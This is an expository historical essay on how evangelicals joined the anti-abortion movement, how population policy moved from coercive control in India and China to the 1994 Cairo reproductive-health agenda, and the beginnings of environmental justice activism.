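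## How opposition to abortion spread from Catholics to evangelical Protestants

Catholic bishops helped protect the nuclear freeze campaign from charges of disloyalty, but their prominence hurt the American movement against abortion. They paid for its first national organization, and most of its members were Catholic, so many Protestants saw it as an attempt to write one church's doctrine into law. This was the movement's main liability. Yet by 1980 evangelical Protestants, who had mostly stayed out of the movement, were more likely than Catholics to oppose abortion.

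People in the movement believe that human life begins at conception and that the law should protect it from then on. Supporters of legal abortion believe that a woman should decide for herself whether to continue a pregnancy, and that bans endanger women's health and deny them equality.

### The bishops' campaign

By the end of the nineteenth century every state banned abortion, generally with an exception to save the woman's life. Between 1967 and 1970, twelve states passed laws that also permitted it for reasons such as health, rape or suspected birth defects. Four more, including New York, allowed it without restriction early in pregnancy. *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) describes how the Catholic Church organized opposition to such laws. In April 1967 the bishops learned that campaigns to liberalize the law had spread from 12 states to 31 in about seven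 months. They voted $50,000 for a national effort under their Family Life Bureau. Its director, Father James McHugh, used the money to start the National Right to Life Committee.

Parishes gave local right-to-life groups meeting rooms, office equipment, recruits and free publicity from the pulpit. When New York considered an abortion reform bill in 1967, priests in most of the state's 1,700 Catholic churches read out a letter from the bishops opposing it. The city's Protestant Council and three Jewish organizations, which favored the bill, protested that the bishops were accusing them of advocating murder. Five years later New York's right-to-life group was still 85 percent Catholic, although its president had tried hard to recruit Protestants and Jews.

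The Catholic Church's ban on contraception made evangelicals harder to recruit. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban in 1968, in an encyclical that listed abortion among the unlawful methods of birth control. Evangelicals had only recently come to accept contraception. Christianity Today's *Protestant Affirmation on Control of Human Reproduction*, a 1968 statement by evangelical scholars, treated the choice of contraceptive as mainly a medical question. Its signers disagreed about whether abortion was sinful but agreed that it was sometimes permissible. Catholics opposed both practices on the basis of natural law, the idea that people can discover what is right by reasoning about the purposes God made them for. Protestants who had rejected that reasoning about contraception had little reason to accept it about abortion.

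Some Baptists feared Catholic power more than they disliked abortion. In January 1973, the Supreme Court ruled in Roe v. Wade that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The newspaper of Virginia's Baptists welcomed the decision as an advance for religious liberty.

A mostly Catholic movement could still win where Catholics were numerous. Reform bills failed in twelve states in 1971 and 1972, and only the governor's veto stopped New York's legislature from restoring the old ban. But five of the earlier reform laws had passed in the South, which had few Catholics. After Roe, the movement needed support in such states too, because it sought a constitutional amendment, which requires two-thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

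### Independence from the bishops

Catholics were looking for arguments that didn't depend on church teaching well before Roe. In 1968 McHugh advised the bishops to cite a 1959 United Nations declaration, which said that children need legal protection "before as well as after birth". Catholic lawyers argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which the civil rights movement had relied on, also covered the unborn. Jack and Barbara Willke, a Catholic couple from Cincinnati, denied in their bestselling *Handbook on Abortion* (1971) that opposition to abortion was a Catholic matter and promised readers factual knowledge. Jack Willke also produced a widely used pamphlet with color photographs of fetal remains, which could persuade people unfamiliar with natural law.

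Early anti-abortion activists were sincere in using the language of rights. Williams (2015), in *The Partisan Trajectory of the American Pro-Life Movement*, shows that many of them were liberal Democrats who saw the unborn as another powerless minority. Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life argued in 1971 that the state should not only ban abortion but also offer pregnant women medical care, financial help and effective welfare programs. In September 1972, several hundred young activists gathered on the Washington Mall, tore up copies of their birth certificates and listened to a folk rock band. Richard John Neuhaus, an antiwar Lutheran minister, condemned both abortion and the war in Vietnam. Senator Edward Kennedy and the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson also opposed abortion at the time.

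The National Right to Life Committee formally separated from the bishops' conference soon after Roe. In March 1973 its board met in Chicago to consider a plan, drawn up with help from the Minnesota group, to reorganize around winning an amendment. That spring the committee incorporated independently, with a board drawn from the state organizations. The reformers did not want to break with the Church. Their plan counted on the cooperation of religious leaders, above all the Catholic bishops, and local groups kept meeting in parish halls. The bishops set up their own lobby for the amendment in 1974.

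The new organization chose Protestants as its public leaders. Marjory Mecklenburg, a liberal Methodist from Minnesota, chaired its first board. She wanted the movement to prevent abortions by supporting contraception and aid to pregnant women, but she lost a struggle over its direction and left in 1974 to found her own group. Mildred Jefferson, a surgeon and a Methodist minister's daughter, served as president from 1975 to 1978. She was the first Black woman to graduate from Harvard Medical School, and her background made it hard for opponents to dismiss her as a mouthpiece for the Catholic bishops. Ronald Reagan, who as governor of California had signed a 1967 law loosening abortion restrictions, saw her on television and wrote to tell her that she had convinced him abortion took a human life.

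Independence removed an obstacle but didn't bring in evangelicals. The Protestants who led state groups before 1973 came almost entirely from the older, more liberal mainline denominations. An Episcopalian led the group in Arizona, a Presbyterian led Michigan's and a Lutheran led North Dakota's. An evangelical who joined would still have found a largely Catholic organization whose other Protestant members mostly didn't share their political views.

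### The Southern Baptists change their minds

Resolutions passed at the annual meetings of the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, record how evangelical opinion changed. They express the delegates' views but don't bind individual churches. The 1971 *Resolution On Abortion* affirmed the sanctity of fetal life but called on members to work for laws allowing abortion in cases of rape, incest or severe fetal deformity, or where the pregnancy was likely to damage the mother's emotional, mental or physical health. Most pastors held similar views. In a 1970 poll cited by Williams, 80 percent opposed removing all restrictions in the first three months, but about 70 percent wanted exceptions for health and for rape or incest.

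In 1974, a year after Roe, Southern Baptist Convention delegates reaffirmed this position in their *Resolution On Abortion And Sanctity Of Human Life*, which called it a "middle ground" between abortion on demand and the view that all abortion is murder. After antiabortion pastors lobbied for something stronger, the 1976 resolution condemned abortion for "selfish non-therapeutic reasons" but still left room for exceptions. In 1980, the delegates first supported laws that would permit abortion only to save the mother's life, according to the Southern Baptist Texan's *From pro-choice to pro-life*.

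The 1980 vote came about partly because theological conservatives had begun to take over the denomination the year before. A dissertation cited by Greenhouse and Siegel found that they used abortion to rally support. But evangelicals outside the denomination were also turning against abortion. New York's 1970 law led to nearly 200,000 legal abortions a year in the state's hospitals, and *Christianity Today*, the leading evangelical magazine, responded with an editorial arguing for the first time that personhood probably begins at or soon after conception. Annual abortions nationwide rose from under 750,000 in 1973 to over 1.5 million in 1980. Evangelicals who had accepted abortion after a rape or to protect a woman's health now saw that most abortions were for other reasons, and clinics were opening even in places like Birmingham, Alabama.

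Evangelicals also formed their own organizations. In 1975 the theologian Harold O. J. Brown founded the Christian Action Council, a Protestant group, with help from Ruth Graham, the wife of the preacher Billy Graham, and C. Everett Koop, a Philadelphia surgeon who later became surgeon general. Evangelicals could now oppose abortion without joining a Catholic organization.

The Presbyterian writer Francis Schaeffer supplied the missing argument. He was at first reluctant to take up abortion because he too thought of it as a Catholic cause. In 1979 he and Koop released *Whatever Happened to the Human Race?*, a book and a film series that toured American cities. According to Schaeffer's son Frank, who directed the films, the Catholic Church helped pay for them.

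Much of what Schaeffer and Koop said about the fetus, and about abortion leading to infanticide and euthanasia, was what Catholics had argued for years. Schaeffer's own contribution was to blame secular humanism, a worldview that in his account had replaced Christian belief in the courts and given judges the power to decide who counted as a person. Catholic liberals had blamed a society that failed its weakest members and had wanted the government to do more for them. By Snow's classification, this shift in blame was frame transformation. Abortion became part of a larger fight over sexual morality and the place of Christianity in public life, which evangelicals had already joined. In 1980, the Southern Baptists passed their abortion resolution alongside others condemning homosexuality and cohabitation outside marriage.

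### Conviction, schools or party strategy

Williams thinks evangelicals joined the movement against abortion mainly because they had come to associate abortion with the sexual revolution and a state that had turned away from Christian values. They cited the Bible, but evangelicals who accepted exceptions in the 1960s had cited it too, so he thinks scripture alone can't explain the change.

In *The Real Origins of the Religious Right*, the historian Randall Balmer argues that segregation drew evangelicals into politics, and he rejects the movement's own account that Roe did. A federal court had ruled in 1971 that racially discriminatory private schools could not be tax-exempt, and in January 1976 the Internal Revenue Service revoked the exemption of Bob Jones University, a fundamentalist college that banned interracial dating. Balmer relies chiefly on Paul Weyrich, a conservative strategist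 who worked with the preacher Jerry Falwell. Weyrich said repeatedly that he had tried and failed to interest evangelicals in abortion, and that government action against Christian schools was what roused them. Balmer also points out, in *The Historian's Pickaxe*, that fourteen years passed before Falwell first described his horror at reading about Roe in the newspaper.

Jonathan Whitehead, an attorney who handles religious liberty cases, attacks this account in *Fact-Checking Randall Balmer's Urban Legend*. He argues that Bob Jones's slow lawsuit can't explain voters who emerged as a force in 1978. He says an IRS proposal in August of that year angered them. It would have presumed that private schools without significant minority enrollment were discriminating unless they took steps to prove otherwise. The agency received 150,000 letters, most of them opposing the proposal, and some came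 from people who didn't object to taxing segregated schools. Whitehead also says that Weyrich never mentioned segregation at the conference Balmer relies on.

Whitehead makes a good case about the dates, but he separates the dispute too sharply from race. In another interview, which Greenhouse and Siegel quote, Weyrich said the government had acted against the schools over "so-called de facto segregation". Many parents surely had other reasons to choose a Christian school, including the Supreme Court's rulings against prayer in public schools. Both men still agree that a conflict over schools did more than Roe to bring evangelicals into national politics.

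Some evangelicals opposed abortion before the IRS made its proposal. Brown founded the Christian Action Council in 1975, and the Evangelical Free Church condemned abortion except to save the mother's life in 1977. Balmer and Williams can both be right, because Balmer's evidence mainly concerns why leaders such as Falwell built a political organization, while Williams's mainly concerns why its members cared about abortion.

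Greenhouse and Siegel describe an earlier attempt to use abortion to win voters. In 1970 a priest in Santa Ana, California, invited his parishioners to register as Republicans after mass, in protest at the state Democratic Party's support for legal abortion. More than 500 did so, and similar drives at other churches brought the total to about 2,000. Democrats charged that Republican officials had arranged the effort as an experiment. In March 1971 Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to President Nixon, called abortion "a rising issue and a gut issue with Catholics" and urged Nixon to overrule the Pentagon's permissive policy on abortions in military hospitals. Nixon did so within two weeks. In the 1972 campaign Republicans called Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, the candidate of "Acid, Amnesty and Abortion".

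The strategists' intentions are clear from the memos, but they were aiming at Catholics, and abortion had little effect on how people voted in 1972. After Roe, Nixon told his aides to keep out of the case. Republican strategists didn't take up the issue seriously until the late 1970s, when Weyrich urged Falwell to make abortion the central issue of his new organization, the Moral Majority, because it could divide the Democrats. Evangelical churches were already turning against abortion by then, so strategists probably didn't create evangelicals' views, though they helped turn those views into Republican votes.

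### What happened to welfare and peace

Williams contrasts the 1972 rally with the January 1981 March for Life. Tens of thousands came to the march, an evangelical musician sang hymns and patriotic songs, and seven of the movement's leaders met President Reagan at the White House. Nobody criticized Reagan's military buildup or talked about poverty.

Evangelicals didn't drive the liberals out. Kennedy had abandoned the movement by 1975, before most evangelicals arrived, and defended public funding of abortion for poor women through Medicaid. Feminists had persuaded many Democrats that a woman's control over her own body was also a civil right, and Roe had made it a constitutional one. Politicians who wanted to defend rights now had to choose between the woman's and the fetus's. As liberals left, the movement's remaining allies were conservatives who disagreed with its founders on almost everything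 else. Weyrich said right-to-lifers had to work with people like him "because no one else cares about protecting the unborn".

Some Catholics tried to keep the wider agenda. Monsignor George Higgins warned in 1980 that the Church might lose the rest of its social program by cooperating with the right on abortion. Church Life Journal's *Catholics and the Rise and Fall of a Consistent Life Ethic* describes how the bishops, whose younger priests mostly leaned left, debated how to present the issue without joining a conservative culture war. Their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons also condemned abortion, and its chief author, Cardinal Joseph Bernardin, went on to argue for a "consistent ethic of life" that opposed abortion, capital punishment and the arms race. No party held all of these positions. Juli Loesch, a former antinuclear activist, helped found the Seamless Garment Network in 1987 to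 lobby for such an ethic, but most of the movement never adopted it. Loesch later wrote articles against premarital sex, and Neuhaus became a Catholic priest and defended the Iraq War.

The movement kept its central demand, legal protection beginning at conception, and evangelicals came to hold it about as strictly as the bishops. For activists like Mecklenburg, though, the mission had also included support for mothers, because it dealt with the reasons women had abortions. Evangelicals later built many pregnancy centers and homes for unmarried mothers, but these were mostly private charities, and the demand for a larger welfare state faded.

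### When the parties sorted

In August 1972 Gallup reported that 64 percent of Americans thought abortion should be a decision for a woman and her doctor. Republicans were more likely to agree (68 percent) than Democrats (59 percent). It took more than fifteen years for Democrats to become the more supportive party. In a 1997 article, the political scientist Greg Adams dated the change by comparing votes in Congress from 1973 to 1994 with General Social Survey data. Greenhouse and Siegel present his results alongside other polls.

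| Evidence | When the present party divide appeared |
|---|---|
| Votes in Congress (Adams) | From 1979 |
| General Social Survey (Adams) | Late 1980s |
| Gallup polls | After 1988 |
| National Election Study (Paul Freedman) | From 1990 |

By the early 1990s, Democrats in Congress took the abortion-rights side in about 80 percent of their votes, and Republicans opposed it just as often. Voters were slower to divide by party. In 1984, 39 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans were pro-choice, Alan Abramowitz told the journalist Thomas Edsall in *Abortion Has Always Been Part of Broader Politics*. Adams concluded that politicians moved first and voters followed, either by changing their minds or by changing parties.

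*Before Reagan* (2019) challenges this conclusion. It finds that by 1970 voters who opposed abortion already tended to be conservative on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism, and that by 1972 they were more likely to vote for Nixon. White evangelical churchgoers also held conservative views on abortion before their leaders mobilized. In this account, Republicans had good reason to oppose abortion once the issue became prominent, because they were already recruiting people who were conservative on race and war.

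The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the 1970s, many conservative white Southerners still called themselves Democrats while voting for Republican presidents. Such a voter would count as an antiabortion Democrat in Adams's data and as part of a conservative bloc in the other study. Politicians probably made abortion a partisan issue, but voters' existing opinions limited which party could take which side.

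Once the parties had taken sides, politicians had less freedom to follow their own consciences. Karol and Thurston, in *From Personal to Partisan*, argue from the California State Assembly that a legislator's religion and background matter less as parties form ties with interest groups. The change was slow. Williams (2018), in *To Recover Bipartisan Appeal, Pro-Life Movement Will Need to Rethink Judicial Strategy*, reports that more than a third of House Democrats still received favorable ratings from National Right to Life in 1992. That year the Democrats refused a speaking slot at their convention to Pennsylvania's governor, Bob Casey, who opposed abortion, and many in the movement took it as proof that the party no longer wanted them.

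### From Roe to Dobbs

The broader movement still couldn't amend the Constitution. In June 1983 a proposal to let Congress and the states restrict abortion got 49 votes in the Senate, far short of the 67 it needed. Opponents of abortion had disagreed about it because it would have permitted bans without requiring any. They then concentrated on electing presidents who would appoint sympathetic judges. This plan depended on evangelical voters and took almost forty years. In June 2022, in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, six justices, all appointed by Republicans, upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, and five of them voted to overturn Roe. More than a dozen states soon banned nearly all abortions. A Catholic movement allied with northern Democrats would have had great difficulty getting Roe overturned, because by the 1980s those Democrats were choosing judges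 who supported it.

People could also agree on overturning Roe without agreeing on what the law should say afterwards. This made the movement partly a conflationary alliance, and its disagreements were already visible among Southern Baptists. In 2021 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention called for abolishing abortion "without exception or compromise". The Florida pastor Tom Ascol, one of the resolution's main supporters, told Southern Baptists to repent of their complicity. Faithwire's *Southern Baptist Convention Calls for Immediate Abolition of Abortion Without Exception* (2021) traces that complicity to the convention's resolutions of 1971 and 1974. A year later some delegates wanted the law to treat women who have abortions as murderers. The Conversation's *The history of Southern Baptists shows they have not always opposed abortion* reports that the convention instead asked its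 members to pray for "abortion-vulnerable women" and stand with them.

Public opinion was another problem for the movement. *Abortion Attitudes and Polarization in the American Electorate* reports that about two-thirds of Americans support legal abortion in many or all circumstances, and describes them as a frustrated majority facing a minority that cares more intensely. Dobbs made some of that majority care more. In August 2022 voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, and in 2023 Ohio voters added abortion rights to their constitution. The number of abortions didn't fall nationally either. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, estimated more than a million in 2023, the most in over a decade, as women traveled to other states or received pills by mail.

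Donald Trump, who had appointed three of the justices in the Dobbs majority, came to see abortion as an electoral liability. In 2024 the Republican Party dropped the call for a constitutional amendment against abortion that had been in its platform since 1980, and left the issue largely to the states. Leaders of the movement objected, but they had few Democratic allies left.

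## Population policy's change of goal to reproductive health

The Catholic Church's ban on contraception also put it at odds with an international movement to slow population growth. Its members are often called neo-Malthusians, after the economist Thomas Malthus, because they regard rapid population growth as a major cause of poverty. Of the five kinds of liability, this movement's was actual wrongdoing. Governments it had advised and helped to fund pushed or forced millions of people into sterilization and abortion. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, the movement's institutions accepted a new goal, reproductive health, which came largely from feminists who had criticized them.

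### Margaret Sanger and the eugenists

Margaret Sanger, who did more than anyone to establish the birth control movement in the United States, started out as a socialist who wanted women to control their own fertility. *Feminists and neo-Malthusians* (Hodgson and Watkins, 1997) shows that the women's movement kept her at a distance. In 1915 she asked 50 prominent women to declare that they believed in and practiced birth control, and they told her to wait until women had the vote. The suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt later declined to sponsor Sanger's American Birth Control League, calling her reform too narrow and "too sordid".

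Eugenists, who wanted to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children, were more welcoming and had the scientific prestige that Sanger needed. She recruited Lothrop Stoddard to her league's board. He had written a book warning that "colored" races would overwhelm the white one. In 1926 she proposed a bonus or pension for "obviously unfit parents" who let doctors sterilize them. The American Eugenics Society endorsed her campaign in 1933.

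Sanger shared much of the eugenists' outlook, so her alliance with them wasn't only tactical. But in finding respectable allies, she had also done what many people would advise a stigmatized movement to do. Within fifteen years the crimes of Nazi Germany had discredited eugenics, and she never publicly distanced herself from it.

### The population establishment

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council, a research body, and Sanger helped found the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF). Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American Eugenics Society, later served as the Council's president, but members of the new network worried mainly about population growth. Public health measures had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, and many members expected this to lead to famine, stalled economies and communist revolutions.

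By the early 1960s, according to Hodgson and Watkins, the network followed a routine. Foundations paid for students from poor countries to study demography in the United States, where they learned to see population growth as a crisis. A survey then showed that people in the students' home countries would use contraception, IPPF helped open a few clinics to prove it, and the government could start a national program. The US government set up its own population offices in 1965 and did much to create the UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA) in 1969. By 1970, 88 percent of Americans believed that the world had a population problem.

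The women of Planned Parenthood brought a mild feminism to this alliance, but men held most of the money and power. The sociologist J. Mayone Stycos wrote in 1968 that when the two groups met at conferences, they eyed each other like guests at "a social function of Ivy League boys and townie girls".

The network's leaders officially favored voluntary programs. When Paul and Anne Ehrlich proposed laws in 1972 that would make a third child illegal and require an abortion, the leaders rejected the idea. They were willing to allow modest payments to people who agreed to use contraception. They had also spent years telling governments that catastrophe was near, which made harsher measures easier to justify.

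### Sterilization in India and one child in China

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency in June 1975 and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took up sterilization as a personal project. In Delhi, his associates bulldozed slums and offered the residents new homes only if they accepted sterilization, according to The New York Sun's *Birth Control*, a review of Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008). Connelly writes, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), that officials also made irrigation water, ration cards, medical care and promotions depend on sterilization. Even policemen and train conductors had sterilization quotas. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* notes that the poor and the lower castes suffered most.

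*Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, repeats figures collected by the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency. Doctors sterilized 2.6 million people in 1975–76, slightly more than the national target of 2.5 million. The next year they sterilized 8.1 million, almost twice the target of 4.3 million. The state of Madhya Pradesh reported 1,001,000 operations against a target of 267,500, and Delhi reported 138,517 against a target of 29,000. The commission heard of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and received 548 complaints about operations on unmarried people. The member of parliament who requested the data also asked how many of the operations were forced, but the ministry did not say. In March 1977 Gandhi lost the general election, partly because of the campaign.

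China's government introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and 1980. Local officials enforced it with fines, dismissals and compulsory contraception, and pressed women into abortions, some late in pregnancy. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions. The government soon let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, but it kept the policy until the end of 2015. Researchers dispute how much the policy lowered the birth rate, because Chinese women were already having fewer than three children on average by 1979, down from nearly six in 1970.

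Connelly, who supports reproductive rights, treats both campaigns as the culmination of the population control movement. MercatorNet's *The shameful history of population control* quotes him as saying that the movement's fatal misconception was to think one could "know other people's interests better than they knew it themselves". The case for holding the movement responsible is strong for India. Coercion there began before the Emergency, as Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* notes, and grew out of a global project. World Bank president Robert McNamara visited in November 1976 and praised the government's determination. China's leaders acted more independently. But in 1983 the United Nations gave its first population awards to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of the one-child policy, which made it hard for the movement to deny responsibility for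 coercion.

### Bucharest and Mexico City

Governments had endorsed individual rights before the worst of this happened. Neo-Malthusians planned the August 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest to get the world to agree to limit population growth. Leaders of poor countries suspected the motives of rich ones and replied that "development is the best contraceptive". Rockefeller publicly changed his mind and agreed with them. The delegates supported family planning, but they based it on the right of couples and individuals to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have.

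Few neo-Malthusians objected, since talk of rights deflected the charge of colonialism. Hodgson and Watkins think the neo-Malthusians conceded more than they realized. If people have a right to decide their own family size, a government needs a very good reason to push them toward a smaller one.

At first they gave up little by making this concession. A secret study for the US National Security Council that year named 13 strategically important countries where population growth should slow. It also recommended that American officials keep repeating their concern for the rights of couples, to "minimize charges of an imperialist motivation". Karan Singh, the Indian minister who had made the slogan about development famous in Bucharest, issued a policy in 1976 that let Indian states make sterilization compulsory.

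At the next conference, in Mexico City in 1984, Ronald Reagan's delegation called population growth a "neutral phenomenon" in economic development. Reagan faced an election that year and had the antiabortion movement to consider. His government stopped paying for the family planning work of foreign organizations that also provided abortions, a rule that became known as the Mexico City policy.

This hurt both feminists and neo-Malthusians, but it didn't bring them together. Feminists cared most about abortion, which neo-Malthusians considered an expensive way to prevent births. Neo-Malthusians preferred sterilization and long-acting contraceptives because they require little of the user, and feminists distrusted these methods for the same reason. Conservatives also opposed coercive family planning, and Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025) point out in *Thirty years of ‘strange bedmates’* that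 conservatives did so before people associated that position with feminism.

### How women's health advocates entered the institutions

The International Women's Health Coalition, which eventually made the alliance, began with neo-Malthusian money. A 1980 grant from the Population Crisis Committee, a lobbying group, helped to set it up, and it promoted early abortion in developing countries. Joan Dunlop became its president in 1984, with Adrienne Germain as vice president. Both had worked in the population establishment, Dunlop as an adviser to Rockefeller and Germain at the Ford Foundation. They widened the coalition's work to women's health in general and found new funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

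Dunlop saw an opportunity, because attacks from the right had left liberals in the population establishment looking for allies. Germain's 1987 paper on reproductive health listed population professionals among the groups that feminists might approach. Demographers used "unmet need" to describe married women who wanted to delay or stop having children but used no contraception. Germain's paper extended the term to unmarried women, and by 1994 feminists were applying it to education, jobs and physical safety.

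The coalition also had to win over other feminists, many of whom thought population policy was inherently coercive. In January 1994, with Ford's money, it brought more than 200 women activists to Rio de Janeiro. After five days they still disagreed about whether population policy was inherently coercive, but they agreed to work within the conference's rules and take a common position. Meanwhile, the coalition's leaders spent about a year persuading Timothy Wirth, who was preparing the US position for President Bill Clinton and had come to the subject as an environmentalist. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–13 September 1994* (1994) credits the last preparatory meeting with moving the focus from family planning to reproductive health, and calls the chapter on women's empowerment much stronger than anyone had expected.

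### The Cairo bargain

Steven Sinding of the Rockefeller Foundation made the argument that made a bargain possible. He calculated from surveys that countries would reach their fertility targets if women had the number of children they wanted. If so, the targets were unnecessary, and neo-Malthusians could drop them without giving up hope of slower population growth.

Delegations from 179 states adopted the Programme of Action by acclamation on September 13, 1994, according to Amref's *ICPD POA summary* (2024). The neo-Malthusians gave up quotas for recruiting contraceptive users and accepted that their clinics would take on maternal health and sexually transmitted infections, which would cost several times as much as family planning alone. The phrase "population problem" does not appear in the text. Its numerical goals for 2015 concerned maternal and child deaths, schooling, and access to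 services.

Feminists accepted a passage saying that slower population growth had helped countries fight poverty and protect the environment. They also accepted a clause ruling out abortion as a method of family planning. Some of the protections were weaker than the feminists' principles called for. In paragraph 7.22 of the United Nations text, governments agreed only to focus "most of their efforts" on education and voluntary measures instead of incentives and penalties. China could therefore sign the text and keep its one-child policy for another two decades.

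In *Women's Rights, Population and Climate Change* (2010), an exchange published by Climate & Capitalism, one writer says that feminists "essentially took over the family planning movement from within". That describes the text agreed at Cairo better than it describes the institutions. USAID (the American aid agency), UNFPA and IPPF still had the money and the clinics, and many of their staff still wanted lower birth rates. Feminists had gained enough authority to define the official goal, which makes Cairo a case of broadening, although the founders' goal almost vanished from the wording.

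Hodgson and Watkins doubted that the alliance would last, because they thought a durable alliance needs a shared ideology, a common goal and benefits for both sides. Sanger and the eugenists had all three, but the two movements at Cairo had only agreed on wording. The feminist leader Bella Abzug had asked at a preparatory meeting whether promises to educate girls were "just more carrots" to persuade them to have fewer children. Demographers knew of countries where birth rates had fallen without equality for women, so they could be tempted by a quicker way to reduce births.

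### Family planning's share of the money

Family-planning advocates say the wider goal took money from the original one. Delegates at Cairo estimated that the full program would cost $18.5 billion a year by 2005, with a third coming from donor countries. According to *The Birth of Reproductive Health*, donors gave $2.3 billion in 2003, against a target of $6.1 billion for 2005. *Population policies, programmes and the environment* (Speidel, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) shows how donors divided the money.

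| Share of donors' population funding | 1995 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 55% ($723 million) | 5% ($407 million) |
| Other basic reproductive health | 18% | 17% |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | 9% | 75% |

In 1994, J. Joseph Speidel, who then ran Population Action International (formerly the Population Crisis Committee), welcomed the "common ground" with feminists. By 2009, he and his coauthors listed the less focused Cairo agenda among the reasons population had been neglected.

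The usual reply is that HIV changed the total. Donors gave $6.1 billion for it in 2007, including treatment that the original Cairo budget had left out. Family planning's share of the remaining money fell too, however:

1995: 55 ÷ (100 − 9) ≈ 60 percent

2007: 0.407 ÷ (8.13 − 6.10) ≈ 20 percent

HIV therefore explains much, but not all, of the fall in family planning's share. Relabeling explains some of the rest, because donors had begun paying for some contraception out of reproductive health budgets. Funding for family planning and reproductive health together rose from roughly $960 million to $1.8 billion, though Cairo's plan implied about $5.6 billion from donors by 2005.

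Opponents of abortion in Congress also cut USAID's population budget in 1996, to 14 percent of the previous year's spending. Hodgson and Watkins saw this as a consequence of the neo-Malthusians' alliance with feminists. But Reagan had put abortion-related conditions on family planning aid ten years before Cairo, and the Rockefeller and Ford foundations had sharply reduced their population funding in the decade after Bucharest. The end of the Cold War removed another reason to give. An unreformed population movement would probably have lost money too, so it is hard to establish how much the Cairo agenda contributed to the decline.

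### The return of numbers

In July 2012 the British government and the Gates Foundation held a summit in London to revive family planning. The summit set a goal of 120 million additional users of modern contraception in the world's poorest countries by 2020. FP2020, the partnership created to pursue that goal, reached about half that number. Its publicity emphasized rights and empowerment, but Senderowicz and Nandagiri compare the goal to the quotas that the Cairo conference was meant to end.

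Betsy Hartmann, a feminist critic of population control, had predicted something like this in 1990, when she charged that the population establishment was adopting the language of women's rights because it was expedient. It would call for educating women, she wrote, but not for land reform or canceling poor countries' debts. Senderowicz and Nandagiri largely agree with her. They cite research from one unnamed FP2020 country that linked the pursuit of new contraceptive users to pressure and even coercion, and studies elsewhere in which health workers were reluctant to remove implants on request. India officially dropped its contraceptive targets in 1996, yet in November 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at sterilization camps in Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had operated on 83 women in a few hours.

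This evidence shows that abuses continued after the language changed, though not how common they are. A global goal for the number of contraceptive users is also less dangerous than a quota that decides whether a policeman is paid, as long as nobody turns the goal into such quotas. Some practices did change. Since 1998 American law has barred quotas and payments for accepting contraception in the family planning projects the United States funds, and India has never repeated a campaign on the scale of 1976. Hartmann was right that many institutions kept their old aim, but if she meant that the new rules would make no difference, she was wrong.

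### Sanger's name and American money

The stigma around population policy has persisted even though its goal has changed. A 2024 commentary, *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action and Cairo Consensus Normalize the Discourse on Population?*, finds that policymakers still avoid the word "population" thirty years after the Cairo conference. Zero Population Growth renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. The Sierra Club, which had helped launch Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, spent years in disputes over population and immigration.

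In July 2020 Planned Parenthood of Greater New York said it would remove Sanger's name from its Manhattan clinic because of her ties to eugenics. In 2021 the head of the national organization wrote that it would stop making excuses for her. Opponents of abortion had by then been citing those ties for decades. Admitting them was more honest than defending her, but it was unlikely to win over people whose main objection was to abortion.

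The United States had been giving about $600 million a year for family planning abroad, more than any other government. In January 2025 President Trump restored the Mexico City policy, and his administration then canceled most of the programs and closed USAID. A year later it extended the policy to most nonmilitary foreign aid and to groups that promote what it calls gender ideology. A 2026 review, *Reproductive health at crossroads*, predicts that the withdrawal of major donors will disrupt services in countries that relied on their funding. The administration also cut off UNFPA under a 1985 law against funding coercive abortion or sterilization, which earlier Republican presidents had applied to the agency because of its work in China. UNFPA denies supporting coercion, and China had ended its one-child policy nine years earlier.

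## Environmental justice and the fight over who sets the agenda

Feminists gained enough authority at Cairo to rewrite the official goal of population policy, but the mostly white, middle-class people who joined the environmental movement in the Earth Day years had much less effect on who ran its large groups. In the 1980s, residents of polluted Black, Hispanic and Native American communities built a separate movement for what they called environmental justice, meaning a fair distribution of pollution and an equal say in decisions about it. They accused the large groups of claiming to represent them without consulting them. Three decades later, the Sierra Club had accepted much of this criticism, and other critics accused it of forgetting its purpose.

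### From Warren County to a national study

In 1978 a contractor illegally dumped oil containing PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, along more than 200 miles of North Carolina roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. Residents sued and lost. When the trucks came in September 1982, people lay down in the road, and the police made more than 500 arrests over the following weeks.

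The Commission for Racial Justice, the civil rights agency of the United Church of Christ, joined the protests. The protests didn't stop the landfill, but they led the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, to study who lived near four landfills in the Southeast. In three of the four communities, most residents were Black.

Four landfills were too few to establish a national pattern, so the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice hired a research firm to study the whole country and published the results in *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). The researchers first compared ZIP code areas with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities, which take other companies' waste for a fee.

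| Facilities in the area | Average minority share of population |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 24% |
| Two or more, or one of the five largest landfills | 38% |

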